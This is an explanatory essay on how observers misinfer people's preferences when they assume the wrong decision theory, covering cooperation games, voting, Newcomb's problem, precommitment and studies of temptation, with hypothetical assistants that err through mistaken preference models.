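The identity holds only if the payoffs are additive, meaning that cooperating costs the player the same amount and gives her partner the same amount whatever the partner does. Hofstadter's payoffs are not additive, because defecting gains $2 against a cooperator and only $1 against a defector. A causal observer needs an altruism weight of at least 0.25 to explain a player's cooperation if she expects her partner to defect, and at least 0.67 if she expects her partner to cooperate. So the inferred generosity depends on what the observer assumes about her expectations.

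*Supplement to “Magical thinking”* (Daley and Sadowski, 2017) shows that altruism and belief in matching also predict different responses to some changes in payoffs. Suppose a player is sure that her partner will defect unless the partner matches her, and the reward for exploiting a cooperator goes up. An altruist becomes more willing to cooperate because her partner will gain more from exploiting her. A selfish player who believes in matching has no such reason to cooperate more.

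Evolutionary biologists have a similar pair of readings for Hamilton's rule, which states that a gene for costly help spreads when *rb* is greater than *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* the cost to the helper and *r* their relatedness. *r* can be read as the weight an animal should put on its relative's offspring, or as a measure of how much more likely helpers are than non-helpers to meet helpers. Bergstrom's *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* defines an index for the second reading, and Skyrms's *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”* uses the formulas of evidential decision theory to calculate fitness in such encounters. Okasha and Martens (2016) note in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* that Hamilton's original derivation assumed additive costs and benefits.

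### Gifts that will not come

The causal observer's error does no harm as long as the player keeps meeting partners she considers equally similar to herself. It leads to wrong predictions when the observer uses the inferred weight in other situations. The table compares the observer's predictions with what the selfish evidential reasoner would do, using the Boltzmann model from the previous section with the same β of 3.

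| She can pay $1 to give $3 to... | Predicted chance that she pays | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| A partner she thinks is 80% likely to match her | 92% | 92% |
| A partner she thinks is 60% likely to match her | 92% | 23% |
| A partner whose choice she already knows | 92% | 5% |
| A stranger who has no choice to make | 92% | 5% |

So the observer will expect her to give to strangers and cooperate with people quite unlike her, and will mostly be wrong. After enough wrong predictions, a good observer would lower the altruism weight it inferred. It would then underpredict her cooperation with similar partners, because no single weight fits both kinds of behavior.

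The error also appears when the observer starts out skeptical of generosity. Suppose it thinks 80% of people are selfish and 20% have an altruism weight of 0.6. If it assumes everyone reasons causally, seeing a person cooperate once in the invented game raises its estimate of the chance that they are an altruist from 20% to 83%. If it allows that 30% of people in each group reason evidentially with a gap of 0.6, the estimate rises only to 43%.

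### Spite that is not there

A second observer makes the opposite assumption, that everyone reasons evidentially and thinks others are 80% likely to match their choice. It sees a causal reasoner who values a stranger's dollar at 60 cents and so pays up to $1.80 to give $3. The assumed belief in matching would fully explain her giving, so the observer concludes that she is selfish. It will not expect her to give to people who can't give back, although she would.

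The same observer does worse with an ordinary selfish person who reasons causally and keeps her dollar. On the observer's assumptions, paying would have been worth 0.8 + 2.4α to her. Because she didn't pay, the observer infers that this value is negative, which puts α below −1/3. Someone with such a weight would pay $1 to make a stranger lose $3. If she refuses to pay even a cent to give someone $3, the observer puts her weight at −0.6 or lower.

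This second error could affect more people than the first, since most people defect in many one-off dilemmas, including Shafir and Tversky's. An observer could avoid inferring spite by not assuming the size of the projection gap, since a selfish evidential reasoner with a gap below a third would also keep her dollar. The error comes from assuming that everyone has the same strong belief. Assuming causal reasoning also gives everyone the same gap, which is zero.

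### What a rule-follower looks like

A person with Kantian preferences of weight κ pays when κG is greater than K, so the observers can't distinguish her from the other two by varying the price.

| Who is choosing | Altruism weight inferred by the causal observer | Altruism weight inferred by the evidential observer |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish evidential reasoner with a gap of 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Causal altruist with a weight of 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
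| Rule-follower with κ = 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Selfish causal reasoner | 0 or lower | −0.6 or lower |

The causal observer's mistake about the rule-follower may go unnoticed for a long time, because she cooperates with dissimilar partners and with people whose move she knows, as an altruist would. She may even give in a one-sided game if a lottery decides who gives. She could ask what she would expect to receive if everyone chosen to give did so, and the answer again favors giving when κG is greater than K. But she cares about the rule, not about how the other person fares. If that person could never have been in her place, it is unclear what her rule requires, and an observer who thinks she is an altruist will expect her to care about them when she may not.

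The evidential observer goes wrong sooner, because it expects no cooperation with dissimilar partners. It also mistakes milder rule-followers for spiteful people. Someone with a κ of 0.4 will pay up to $1.20 to give $3. An evidential reasoner with a gap of 0.6 would pay up to $1.80, so the observer infers an altruism weight of −0.26.

### Whether people who cooperate also give

The *dictator game* is a natural way to check the causal reading. One person decides how to divide some money and the other has no say, so beliefs about what the other will choose cannot matter. If cooperation came entirely from altruism, people should be as generous in this game as their cooperation implies.

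In the 2026 experiment on generosity and the disjunction effect, students who gave more to a stranger also cooperated more, so an observer has some basis for treating cooperation as a sign of generosity. But the correlation only shows that generous people cooperate more than others do. It would still hold if the inferred weights were too high for everyone.

Daley and Sadowski cite an experiment by Ellingsen and colleagues that made the other player in a prisoner's dilemma passive, so that one person alone picked the payoffs for both. People then chose the selfish option more often. If payoffs are additive, a causal altruist should act the same way in both situations, while a selfish evidential reasoner should stop cooperating once her partner has no choice to make. However, people who want to return a kindness they expect will also cooperate less with a passive partner, who has no chance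 to be kind. The drop in cooperation therefore shows that altruism is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't establish that evidential reasoning accounts for the remainder.

The best data would come from the same people in both situations. Blanco et al. (2011) compared each person's choices across several games, whereas most earlier tests had compared different samples' choices in different games. The correlations they found between games don't fit a standard model of inequality aversion, assuming the players had correct beliefs about one another. Either the model of the players' preferences or the assumption about their beliefs could be wrong.

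With additive payoffs, the two readings could be compared on one scale. Suppose someone will pay up to $1.50 to give $3 in the dilemma, but only up to $0.60 to give a passive stranger $3. Her altruism weight is 0.60 / 3, or 0.2, and the formula for A implies a gap of (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.1), or a third. This calculation attributes the whole difference between the two amounts to her belief in matching, so a third is too high if she also likes to return kindness.

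### How much estimated altruism could be belief

Economists do a kind of goal inference when they estimate social preferences. They start with a utility function that has unknown weights on things like the other person's payoff, then look for the weights that best explain people's choices. If they ignored beliefs and used only simultaneous dilemmas with additive payoffs, all of the altruism they found could in principle come from people believing that their choices are correlated with the other person's. The better studies take beliefs into account and don't rely only on dilemmas of this kind.

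In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020), 96 students in Zürich played a sequential prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 5. Each student chose a first move and a reply to each possible first move. They also estimated how often others would cooperate in reply, and the researchers paid them for accuracy. A lottery then decided who moved first.

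In the study, 47% of students chose to cooperate in reply to a cooperator, giving up 20 points so that the other player would gain 25. Since a reply follows a known move, this looks like good evidence that much cooperation has nothing to do with belief in correlation. But it isn't simple altruism either, because 38% of the students returned cooperation and answered defection with defection. No single weight on the other player's points would lead an altruist to do both, since the first requires a weight of at least 0.8 and the second a weight of at most 0.125.

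Miettinen and colleagues found that pure altruism could account for the behavior of 44% of the students, compared with 28% for self-interest. Reciprocity and Kantian preferences could each account for 83%. The Kantian model is compatible with a wider range of behavior, so it can get a high score more easily, but it still did much better than altruism after the researchers corrected for this. When they fitted a single set of weights to all the students, the best-fitting values of the altruism weight and κ were both zero.

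Knowing the students' beliefs changes what an observer can infer from their first moves. On average, students expected 49% of others to return cooperation and 20% to cooperate after a defection. For a selfish player with those beliefs, defecting is slightly better. An observer who assumed that everyone held the average belief would therefore need to assume some concern for others to explain why 56% of students cooperated as first movers. But the students who returned cooperation and punished defection expected, on average, 67% of others to return cooperation and 12% to cooperate after a defection. With those beliefs, cooperating first is better even for a selfish causal reasoner, and 33 of these 36 students did so.

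The researchers also estimated what influenced students' expectations. A student's expected rate of cooperation rose by 0.53 percentage points for each point in the true rate, and was 27 points higher if the student would have cooperated in the same position. Optimism had a smaller effect. As explained earlier, differences between people are not a projection gap. But even if every student treated their final choice as evidence that shifted their expectation by the full 27 points, the gap would be 0.27, which is too small to justify paying $1 to give $3.

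*Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (Van Leeuwen and Alger, 2023), a similar study, estimated the weights in more detail. In the Netherlands, 136 people played 18 games, split equally among sequential prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games. In the trust games, the first player can pass up a safe payoff and rely on the second player to share a larger one. In the ultimatum games, the second player can reject an unequal offer, which lowers both players' payoffs. Participants again chose for both roles and stated their beliefs about others.

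The utility function had weights for dislike of being behind, dislike of being ahead and Kantian concern. Van Leeuwen and Alger show that without the Kantian term, the model can explain why a second player shares in a trust game only by a dislike of being ahead, because nothing else in the function could lead her to give money away. With the term included, she may share even if she is indifferent to being ahead or enjoys it. Leaving out the Kantian term therefore makes a player appear concerned for the other player, as leaving out evidential reasoning does in the invented game.

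For the average participant, the dislike of being ahead was 0.24, which means valuing a dollar for someone poorer at roughly a third of a dollar for oneself, and κ was 0.10. These figures assume that people are neutral about risk. When the researchers instead assumed that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, the dislike of being ahead fell to about zero (−0.01) and κ rose to 0.20. The second version fitted the choices better. So the data don't settle how much of the sharing came from concern about the other person's payoff, because the estimate can change with an assumption unrelated to other people.

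The inferred preferences also depended on the beliefs attributed to people. In one check, the researchers replaced participants' stated beliefs with the true frequencies. Under the stated beliefs, one of the groups they had identified, about two-fifths of participants, appeared to dislike being behind and to be indifferent to being ahead. Under the true frequencies, the same group appeared to enjoy being ahead, and the model fitted less well. This is a mild, real example of the invented observer's mistake of attributing to people a belief they don't hold and then inferring spite.

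### Why elicited beliefs do not remove the problem

Van Leeuwen and Alger address magical thinking by arguing that a biased belief about the other player would show up in the stated beliefs, leaving the Kantian term to measure something else. This works for a person who is just too optimistic about others, but less well for an evidential reasoner, because participants stated one belief for each decision, after they had chosen. The model holds that belief fixed when it compares the participant's choice with the alternatives. An evidential reasoner would have held a different belief if she had chosen differently, and the data don't include that belief.

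The Kantian term could capture what is missing. A selfish player who thinks the other will match her with probability κ, and will otherwise choose independently, values her options just as someone with a Kantian weight of κ does. So some of the estimated κ of 0.10 to 0.20 may be a belief in correlation. Even if all of it were, the average gap would be well short of the third that the invented game requires. The term also improved predictions only slightly, raising the share of correctly predicted choices in games left out of the estimation from 55.2% to 55.5% when the researchers fitted each person separately and assumed risk neutrality.

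Choosing for both roles in advance creates a subtler difficulty. In the Zürich game, a student who decides to return cooperation may take this as a sign that others have decided the same, which would benefit her if the lottery made her the first mover. If she is a selfish evidential reasoner who plans to cooperate first and expects 56% of others to do so, returning cooperation is worth it to her when her gap is above 0.45. Belief in correlation can therefore influence even the replies, though few people are likely to have reasoned this far. Miettinen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Brandts and Charness that found no significant difference in conditional cooperation between people who chose in advance and those who responded to an actual move.

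It seems unlikely that most of the apparent concern for others in these studies is really evidential reasoning. But researchers could only find this out by paying people to state their beliefs and by letting them respond to the other player's move when they already knew it. A system that learns from ordinary behavior, such as joining strikes, keeping to fishing limits and voting, usually has neither kind of information.

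### Bargaining and voting for someone else

Suppose an assistant sees the selfish evidential reasoner cooperate, assigns her an altruism weight of 0.6, and then negotiates a contract for her. One version pays her $500 and the other side $200. Another pays her $450 and the other side $300. The assistant values the first at 500 + 0.6 × 200 = 620 and the second at 450 + 0.6 × 300 = 630, so it chooses the second and gives away $50 that she wanted to keep. An assistant that wrongly assigns a selfish causal reasoner a weight of −1/3 will accept $480 for that client instead of $500 in order to cut the other side's payment from $200 to $100.

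Correcting the preferences alone may not be enough. An assistant that knows the evidential reasoner is selfish, but chooses for her by causal reasoning, will defect in every one-off dilemma. If the other side uses the same assistant, both will defect and get nothing, when each could have had $2 by cooperating. She would probably want it to cooperate, even with a person quite unlike her, because the choices that need to match are now the assistants'. The mistaken weight of 0.6 would have led to the right choice in this case.

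Voting magnifies the error because the chance of casting the deciding ballot is small. Suppose voting costs a woman $10 in time, her side's victory is worth $1,000 to her, and her ballot has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election. If she reasons evidentially, she votes as long as her turnout raises her estimate of her side's chances by more than one percentage point. An observer who assumes she reasons causally calculates that her ballot is worth a tenth of a cent to her and looks for another motive. If ten million other people would each gain $100 from the victory, an altruism weight of 0.01 is enough to explain her vote.

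That looks like a modest amount of public spirit. But suppose the assistant later votes for her on a measure that would cost her $50,000 and give ten million people $1 each. With a weight of 0.01, those dollars are worth $100,000 to her, so the assistant votes yes, although she would have voted no.

An evidential observer can greatly underestimate how much someone who stays home cares about the election. If it assumes that she sees her own turnout as adding a percentage point to her side's chance of winning, it will conclude that victory is worth less than $1,000 to her. But she may be a causal reasoner who would pay $100,000 for her side to win, and who stays home because a one-in-a-million chance of that is worth only ten cents. An assistant that made this mistake while bargaining over policy for her might trade the issue away for $2,000.

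Both models would fail a rule-follower who votes because she thinks everyone should. In a safe race, her ballot will almost certainly not decide the result, and her turnout is hardly evidence about it either. Under both models, the ballot is then worth less than the trouble of filling it in, so either assistant would leave it blank even though she would have voted.

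## How the wrong decision theory misreads precommitment

People sometimes pay to restrict their own later options. A saver may lock money away until December, and a gym member may agree to lose $80 if she stays at home. This kind of precommitment can be evidence of what people want from their future selves, but the price someone will pay for it also depends on how she expects to choose later, which depends on how she reasons.

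### What binding is worth before and after a prediction

In a version of Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1, the other holds $3 or nothing, and the predictor is 90% accurate. Before the prediction, someone offers to bind the player to one-boxing. A causal reasoner knows that she will otherwise take both boxes and that the predictor will probably foresee this, so she expects $1 + 0.1 × $3 = $1.30. If bound, she expects 0.9 × $3 = $2.70, so she will pay up to $1.40 to be bound. Once the contents are fixed, she will pay nothing, because binding can only lose her the sure dollar.

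An evidential reasoner expects to one-box anyway, so she pays nothing at either time.

One-boxing is the best policy to commit to in advance, but *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) points out that causal decision theory recommends two-boxing. A causal reasoner would therefore want to commit to one-boxing while knowing that, without a binding commitment, she will later take both boxes, much like a dieter who plans to skip dessert but knows she will eat it.

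In one of the table's two variations, the predictor can see the binding and so cannot be wrong about someone who is bound. In the other, both boxes are transparent, and the binding applies only if the player finds the $3 there.

| Binding on offer | Causal reasoner pays up to | Evidential reasoner pays up to |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | $1.40 | Nothing |
| After the prediction | Nothing | Nothing |
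| Before the prediction, visible to the predictor | $1.70 | $0.30 |
| Before the prediction, transparent boxes | $1.50 | $1.50 |

The last row follows MacDermott and colleagues, who show that both kinds of reasoner would accept binding when the boxes are transparent, because each knows that she would take both boxes once she saw the money. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes a similar case, in which a traveler stranded in the desert needs a driver to believe that she will pay him in town. A causal reasoner knows that she won't pay once she is there, so she has to pay extra to restrict her own options. A follower of functional decision theory would pay the driver without being bound.

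Whether a causal reasoner wants to commit to a choice in advance depends on what the commitment would change. *Functional Decision Theory* describes offering her two binding commitments, one to one-box and one to refuse to smoke when a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. She should accept the first because it affects the prediction, and reject the second because it cannot affect the lesion.

Suppose an observer uses these offers to find out what a player wants. Box B may now hold a concert ticket instead of $3, and the player pays for binding in cash. If the ticket is worth *v* dollars to a causal reasoner, binding before the prediction is worth 0.8*v* − 1 dollars to her. When a player refuses to pay even a cent, an observer who assumes causal reasoning concludes that the ticket is worth at most $1.25 to her. But she may be an evidential reasoner who would give $100 for the ticket and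 refuses because she is confident that she will leave the dollar behind without being bound.

None of the Newcomb experiments described earlier let participants bind themselves before the prediction, so there are no data to compare with these prices. Schwarz's students defended a choice made after the prediction with an argument for committing before it, which suggests that people may not distinguish the two times as sharply as either theory does.

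Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle raises the same issue. A person receives a large sum for sincerely *intending* to drink a disgusting but harmless toxin. Once a brain scan confirms the intention, she can keep the money without drinking. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, calls the puzzle closely related to Newcomb's problem. It resembles the transparent version because she already has the money when she decides whether to drink. Causal and evidential reasoners would both refuse the toxin, and both would pay beforehand for something that forced them to drink it.

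In *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?* (2007), the psychiatrist George Ainslie describes putting the puzzle to lecture audiences. Most people said at first that they would have no reason to drink once they had the money. When he pointed out that foreseeing this would stop them from forming the intention to drink, they became raucous and looked for ways around the problem. Experiments on the puzzle have tested whether people regard intentions as voluntary, which provides little evidence of how much they would pay to be bound.

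### A temptation that returns every day

Most research on precommitment concerns temptation, so here is a second invented example. An indulgence gives a woman 6 units of pleasure today and costs her 10 units of health later. She has a present bias and gives everything after today a weight of 0.5. The same temptation will come on ten days. From today's point of view, the value of indulging is

today: 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1

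each later day: 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2

If she reasons causally and sees no connection between the days, she indulges today and wishes she could resist on the other nine. She also knows she will feel the same way tomorrow. A device that stopped her from indulging on those nine days would be worth 18 units to her now.

Suppose instead that she treats today's choice as evidence about the later ones. Let *r* be her projection gap, with her later selves in place of the other player: how much higher she puts the chance of resisting on a later day if she resists today than if she indulges. Resisting today costs her 1 unit and improves her expectations for the other nine days by 18*r*, so she resists if

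*r* > 1/18

or about 6 percentage points. Even a weak believed correlation is enough.

If she is also sure that resisting today means resisting on every later day, a device is worth only 1 unit to her. It would settle the later days, so she could indulge today without that being a bad sign about them. If she thought she had a 10% chance of lapsing on each later day, the device would be worth 2.8 units. The device's value to her depends on how confident she is, whereas her decision to resist depends on *r*.

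The reasoning fails on the tenth day, when there are no later days to learn about, so she indulges. If she foresees this on the ninth day, resisting then is no longer a sign that she will resist on the tenth, and the argument for resisting can fail in the same way on each earlier day, back to today. The example therefore fits temptations with no known last day better than a fixed run of ten days.

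An observer might assume that she reasons causally and treats each day separately. When she turns down 6 units now to avoid losing 10 later, this observer infers that she gives the future a weight of at least 0.6, and so takes her to be more patient than she is. The observer will then expect her to resist the same temptation when it comes only once, but she will indulge, because she discounts the later loss to 5, which is less than the 6 she gains now. An assistant with this model might book her into a casino hotel on a trip she will never repeat, expecting her to stay out of the casino.

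A larger temptation could expose the mistake. If today's pleasure rises to 12 and *r* is 0.5, indulging is worth 7 units to her today but worsens her expectations by 9, so she still resists. The observer would have to give her a weight of at least 1.2, meaning she cares more about later than about now. But she might treat such a large temptation as an exception that is no evidence of how she will act on ordinary days, and then she would give in.

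### Precedent and habit

Ainslie has long argued that willpower works roughly like this. In *Willpower with and without effort* (2021), he describes *resolve* as seeing a current choice as a test case for a whole set of future choices, which leads a person to follow what he calls personal rules. For a dieter, eating one chocolate does little direct harm, but it damages the credibility of her diet, and with it her hope of getting the diet's benefits. Personal rules can allow exceptions, such as a cigarette on one's birthday, as long as they are too distinctive to become common excuses.

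Much of this reasoning is causal, though it sounds evidential. In Ainslie's account, a woman who lapses today expects less of herself tomorrow. She then has less to gain from resisting tomorrow, which makes another lapse more likely. He calls this diagnostic thinking that is also causal, and suggests that people one-box in Newcomb's problem because it reminds them of temptation. In his comparison, the person is her own predictor, the sure prize is the pleasure of giving in once, and the opaque box holds the rewards she can expect if she is someone who resists. However, her choice can still affect those rewards, unlike the contents of Newcomb's box, which are already fixed.

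His classroom example is also causal. He goes along the rows of an audience, and each person can either take a dollar or have him give everyone a dime. Later people hear what earlier ones chose, so a causal reasoner may choose the dimes in the hope that others will keep doing the same.

Today's choice can therefore be connected to tomorrow's in three ways. Indulging may strengthen a craving, which is habit in the ordinary sense. It may damage a person's confidence, as Ainslie proposes. Or it may only reveal how much self-control she already had, in which case a common cause explains the correlation and she faces a Newcomb-like dilemma. If resisting today *causes* the chance of resisting on each later day to rise by *h*, a causal reasoner resists when *h* is more than 1/18, which is the evidential condition with *h* in place of *r*. An observer who wrongly assumed a habit would still infer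 her weight of 0.5 correctly, but would be wrong about why she resists.

Ainslie's best-known argument does not separate these possibilities. In a thought experiment he calls Monterosso's problem, an angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Lecture audiences agree that she has no reason to refuse a cigarette today. They say the same if the angel tells her she will never smoke after today. Ainslie concludes that today's choice matters as a precedent. But the angel's news rules out every connection between today's choice and her later smoking, including habit, so the audiences' answers don't show which connection people normally rely on.

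Research on addiction offers some support for a causal route through belief. People who lapse after a period of success report a sudden drop in their confidence that they can resist. In a 1977 experiment that Ainslie cites, alcoholics' craving followed from their *belief* that they had drunk alcohol, not from the alcohol itself. But in unpublished interviews, Ainslie asked people who were trying to break a bad habit whether backsliding today would make it harder to resist tomorrow, and they were almost as likely to say no as yes. The philosopher Richard Holton, in his lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009), also questions whether "If I hold out now, I will hold out in the future" is accurate information about oneself, and offers Newcomb's problem as an extreme case.

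### Experiments on linked choices

According to Ainslie's theory, people are more patient when they choose for a whole series at once, which psychologists call *choice bundling*, and they treat a single choice as a prediction of the series. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

Bundling should work if people discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, which means that value falls steeply at first and then levels off:

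V = A / (1 + *k*D)

Here A is the amount, D the delay and *k* the person's impatience. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, give an example with a *k* of 0.003 per day. At that rate, $1,000 in a year is worth $477 now, so the person prefers $500 today. If one decision settles three such choices a year apart, the three $1,000 payments are worth a total of $1,024 now and the three $500 payments $895, so the person waits for the larger payments.

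Stein and Madden tested this online with 252 adults, who chose between imaginary sums paid all at once or in three or nine installments. People were willing to wait longer when the choice covered more installments. The total stayed the same, so larger rewards could not explain the difference. Ainslie and Monterosso found that even rats choose the larger, later reward more often when one choice determines the reward on three trials. But in these experiments the experimenter bundled the rewards, so each choice really did determine the whole series, and a causal reasoner should respond to the bundling too.

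To test self-prediction, researchers have to leave the later choices open. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, covers four bundling experiments, three of which made people more patient. Two of the four, one by Kirby and Guastello and one by Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, compared three groups. The first group made separate choices over several weeks. The second did the same, but researchers suggested at the start that a person's first choice usually predicts the later ones. The third had to choose for the whole series at once. In both experiments, the suggestion made people more patient, and having to choose for the whole series made them more patient still.

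The suggestion changed what people believed about their later choices without changing any payoff, which is close to what a test of evidential reasoning needs. But it did not explain *why* one choice predicts another, so participants could have attributed the link to habit. They may also have taken the suggestion as a hint that the researchers approved of patience. Ainslie himself calls the results undramatic.

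Without such a suggestion, thinking about future choices can make people less restrained. In *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, Khan and Dhar (2007) offered students a large cookie or a plain fat-free yogurt. When this was the only choice, 47% took the cookie. When students knew they would have the same choice a week later, 90% did. In a third group, the researchers added that today's choice was the best indicator of next week's, and the share fell to 53%.

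The fall from 90% to 53% shows that people choose differently when they believe their choices are connected. But an evidential reasoner who wants to eat yogurt next week should take the cookie *less* often than someone with only one choice to make, and 53% is no lower than the 47% who took it in the single-choice group. The message seems to have removed an excuse for indulging without adding a reason to abstain. Khan and Dhar explain that people feel less guilty about indulging now because they expect to be good later. In a similar choice between magazines, 67% of participants predicted that they would pick a serious one the following week, but only 36% of a comparable group did. However, the test involved just one later choice, which gives an evidential reasoner less reason to abstain than a longer series would. With the payoffs in the invented example, a single later day would justify resisting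 today only if *r* were above 0.5.

Another of their experiments comes close to Monterosso's problem. The researchers told some students which snack they would receive the next week.

| Next week's snack | Share who took the cookie today |
|---|---|
| None mentioned | 47.5% |
| Free choice | 70% |
| Yogurt | 90% |
| Cookie | 42.5% |

If students restrained themselves only to set a precedent, nearly all of them should have taken the cookie whichever snack was fixed for next week. Nearly all did when that snack was yogurt, but most chose yogurt when it was another cookie. The students didn't choose next week's snack, so today's choice could neither cause it nor be a sign of it. They seem to have cared about the combination of the two snacks, a preference the invented example leaves out because it treats each day separately.

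The most direct attempt to observe self-prediction found little of it. In an experiment by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann that Ainslie describes, 200 adults did long, boring tasks on two occasions a week apart. Before each, they said how much they intended to do and how much they expected to do. They showed little awareness that their first performance would help predict their second. Ainslie objects that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably did not see their intentions as resolutions. He may be right, but his central claim still has little experimental support.

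### What a commitment contract reveals

A causal reasoner with a present bias should want to restrict her later choices, yet few people do so outside experiments. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson (2015) observes that most participants decline commitment even when researchers offer it, and rarely agree to pay much for it.

Laibson shows that people can have a self-control problem, and no personal rules to manage it, and still not want to commit themselves. In his main example, a person who gives the future a weight of 0.7 has to do a one-hour task. Her time is worth between $0 and $40 an hour, depending on the day, and each day of delay costs her $5. She knows that she will procrastinate, but still prefers that to a deadline that might fall on a busy day. Commitment becomes less attractive if she underestimates her present bias, and a $5 fee removes most of the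 remaining demand.

The same thing can happen in the temptation example. Suppose the indulgence is worth 16 units instead of 6 on some later days, perhaps because of a friend's wedding. Binding herself gains her 2 units on an ordinary day and loses her 3 on a special one. If 40% of days are special, a commitment device is worth nothing to her, even though she reasons causally and knows exactly how weak she is.

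Choosing a commitment is just as ambiguous. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came often enough over the next four weeks. The conditional payment can never be larger, so choosing it looks like a wish to be bound. Of the members, 64% chose the conditional payment when it required 8 visits, 49% when it required 12 and 32% when it required 16.

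The researchers also offered members $80 if they came *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, and about half of those who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less, though hardly anyone can want both. Carrera and colleagues suggest that people misjudge what such contracts are worth or feel some pressure to say yes. Mistakes greatly inflate take-up when few people want a contract. If 5% want one and 10% of all choices are errors, 14% will take it.

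Some gym members received information about their past attendance and learned that people at the gym tend to overestimate how often they will go. They became less likely to take a contract to exercise more, which makes sense if they now saw a greater risk of losing the $80. The researchers estimate that people who took the contracts were, on average, $8 to $19 worse off. *When Commitment Fails* similarly reports that 55% of low-income savers who chose their own savings plans and penalties defaulted and lost money.

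People may also bind themselves for reasons other than fear of temptation. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants who had chosen a larger reward that took more effort very rarely gave up on it. The paper's title describes precommitment as a way to increase motivation.

Carrera and colleagues prefer to measure how much people value a reward for each gym visit. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If she would pay more than that, the excess is how much she values getting herself to go more often. On average, members valued each additional visit by their future selves at $1.78 to $3.00. The researchers estimate from these answers and actual attendance that members gave the future a weight of 0.55 but believed they gave it 0.84.

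This measure is much better than counting contracts, but the model behind it still treats each visit as a separate causal choice. A woman with a weight of 0.55 might go to the gym every Monday because she would see skipping once as a sign that she is giving up. She predicts her attendance correctly and would pay nothing extra to motivate herself, so the model would classify her as having little or no present bias. If many members were like her, the true average weight would be below 0.55. Nobody has measured how many are, because members in the study were not asked what they thought one visit showed about the next.

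### Mistaking a need for a taste

An observer who assumes that everyone reasons evidentially makes a different mistake about people who pay to commit themselves. In Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $3, the observer expects the player to one-box without any commitment. When a causal reasoner pays $1.40 to be bound to one-box before the prediction is made, the observer can explain the payment only by supposing that she enjoys having fewer options.

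In the temptation example, the observer makes two errors. Suppose it assumes an *r* of 0.8 and first sees the causal reasoner indulge when no device is available. The observer believes that indulging took away 10 units of her health and worsened her prospects for nine later days. She would accept that for 6 units of pleasure only if she gave the future a weight below 0.155, so the observer concludes that she is far more impatient than she is. Then she offers 18 units for a device that covers those nine days. Someone with a weight of 0.155 would offer at most 5.6, so the observer attributes the other 12 to a liking for restriction.

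An assistant that inferred this might lock up her savings, buy her nonrefundable tickets and block websites she has never had trouble leaving. She wanted to limit only one temptation and keep her freedom everywhere else.

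## Observations that separate reasoning from preference

To correct these mistakes, an observer has to find or create situations in which the rival explanations predict different choices. More observations of the same kind of choice will not help if the explanations all predict those choices equally well.

In the game where two strangers can each pay $1 to give the other $3, suppose each thinks the other is 80% likely to choose as she does. A selfish causal reasoner keeps her dollar. At least four other kinds of player pay: a selfish evidential reasoner, a causal altruist with an altruism weight of 0.6, a rule-follower with a κ of 0.6, and a reciprocator. The reciprocator reasons causally and values her partner's dollar at 60 cents if her partner pays and at nothing otherwise.

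The table gives each player's predicted response to five tests. The amounts in the third column are the most each player would pay to give $3 when both players face the same price.

| | Reveal the other's move | Make the gift one-sided | Let the other see her move, with the same 80% match | Offer binding to one-box in Newcomb's problem | Ask what she expects after each act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
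| Selfish causal reasoner | Never pays | Keeps her dollar | Rises from $0 to $1.80 | Pays $1.40 before the prediction, nothing after | Answers don't affect her choice |
| Selfish evidential reasoner | Never pays | Keeps her dollar | Stays at $1.80 | Pays nothing at either time | Pays if her projection gap is above a third |
| Causal altruist | Always pays | Pays | Rises from $1.80 to $2.65 | Pays $1.40 before, nothing after | Answers don't affect her choice |
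| Reciprocator | Pays only a cooperator | Keeps her dollar | Rises from $1.44 to $2.38 | Pays $1.40 before, nothing after | Pays if she thinks the other is over 56% likely to pay |
| Rule-follower | Always pays | Pays if she might have been the recipient | Rises from $1.80 to $2.52 | Pays $1.40 before, nothing after | Answers don't affect her choice |

Revealing the other player's move distinguishes more pairs of player types than any other observation. Combined with what each player does when she doesn't know the move, it distinguishes every pair except the altruist and the rule-follower, who both cooperate whether the other player's move is cooperation, defection or unknown. Someone who cooperates only because she hasn't thought the cases through will also stop cooperating when she learns the move, so an observer should first ask her to work out what she would do in each case.

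Making the gift one-sided distinguishes the altruist from both selfish players and from the reciprocator. It doesn't distinguish the evidential reasoner from the reciprocator, because both give in the original game and stop giving when the gift is one-sided.

Letting the other player see her move adds causal influence to a correlation that was already there. The most the evidential reasoner will pay stays the same, because only the correlation matters to her. The others will all pay more, because paying then makes it more likely that they will get $3 back. This test separates the evidential reasoner from everyone else. It also picks out the selfish causal reasoner, whose limit starts at zero, but the limits of the other three are too similar to tell apart in practice. Robinson and colleagues made this kind of comparison with business problems, but they asked students only whether they would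 cooperate, which revealed less than asking how much they would pay.

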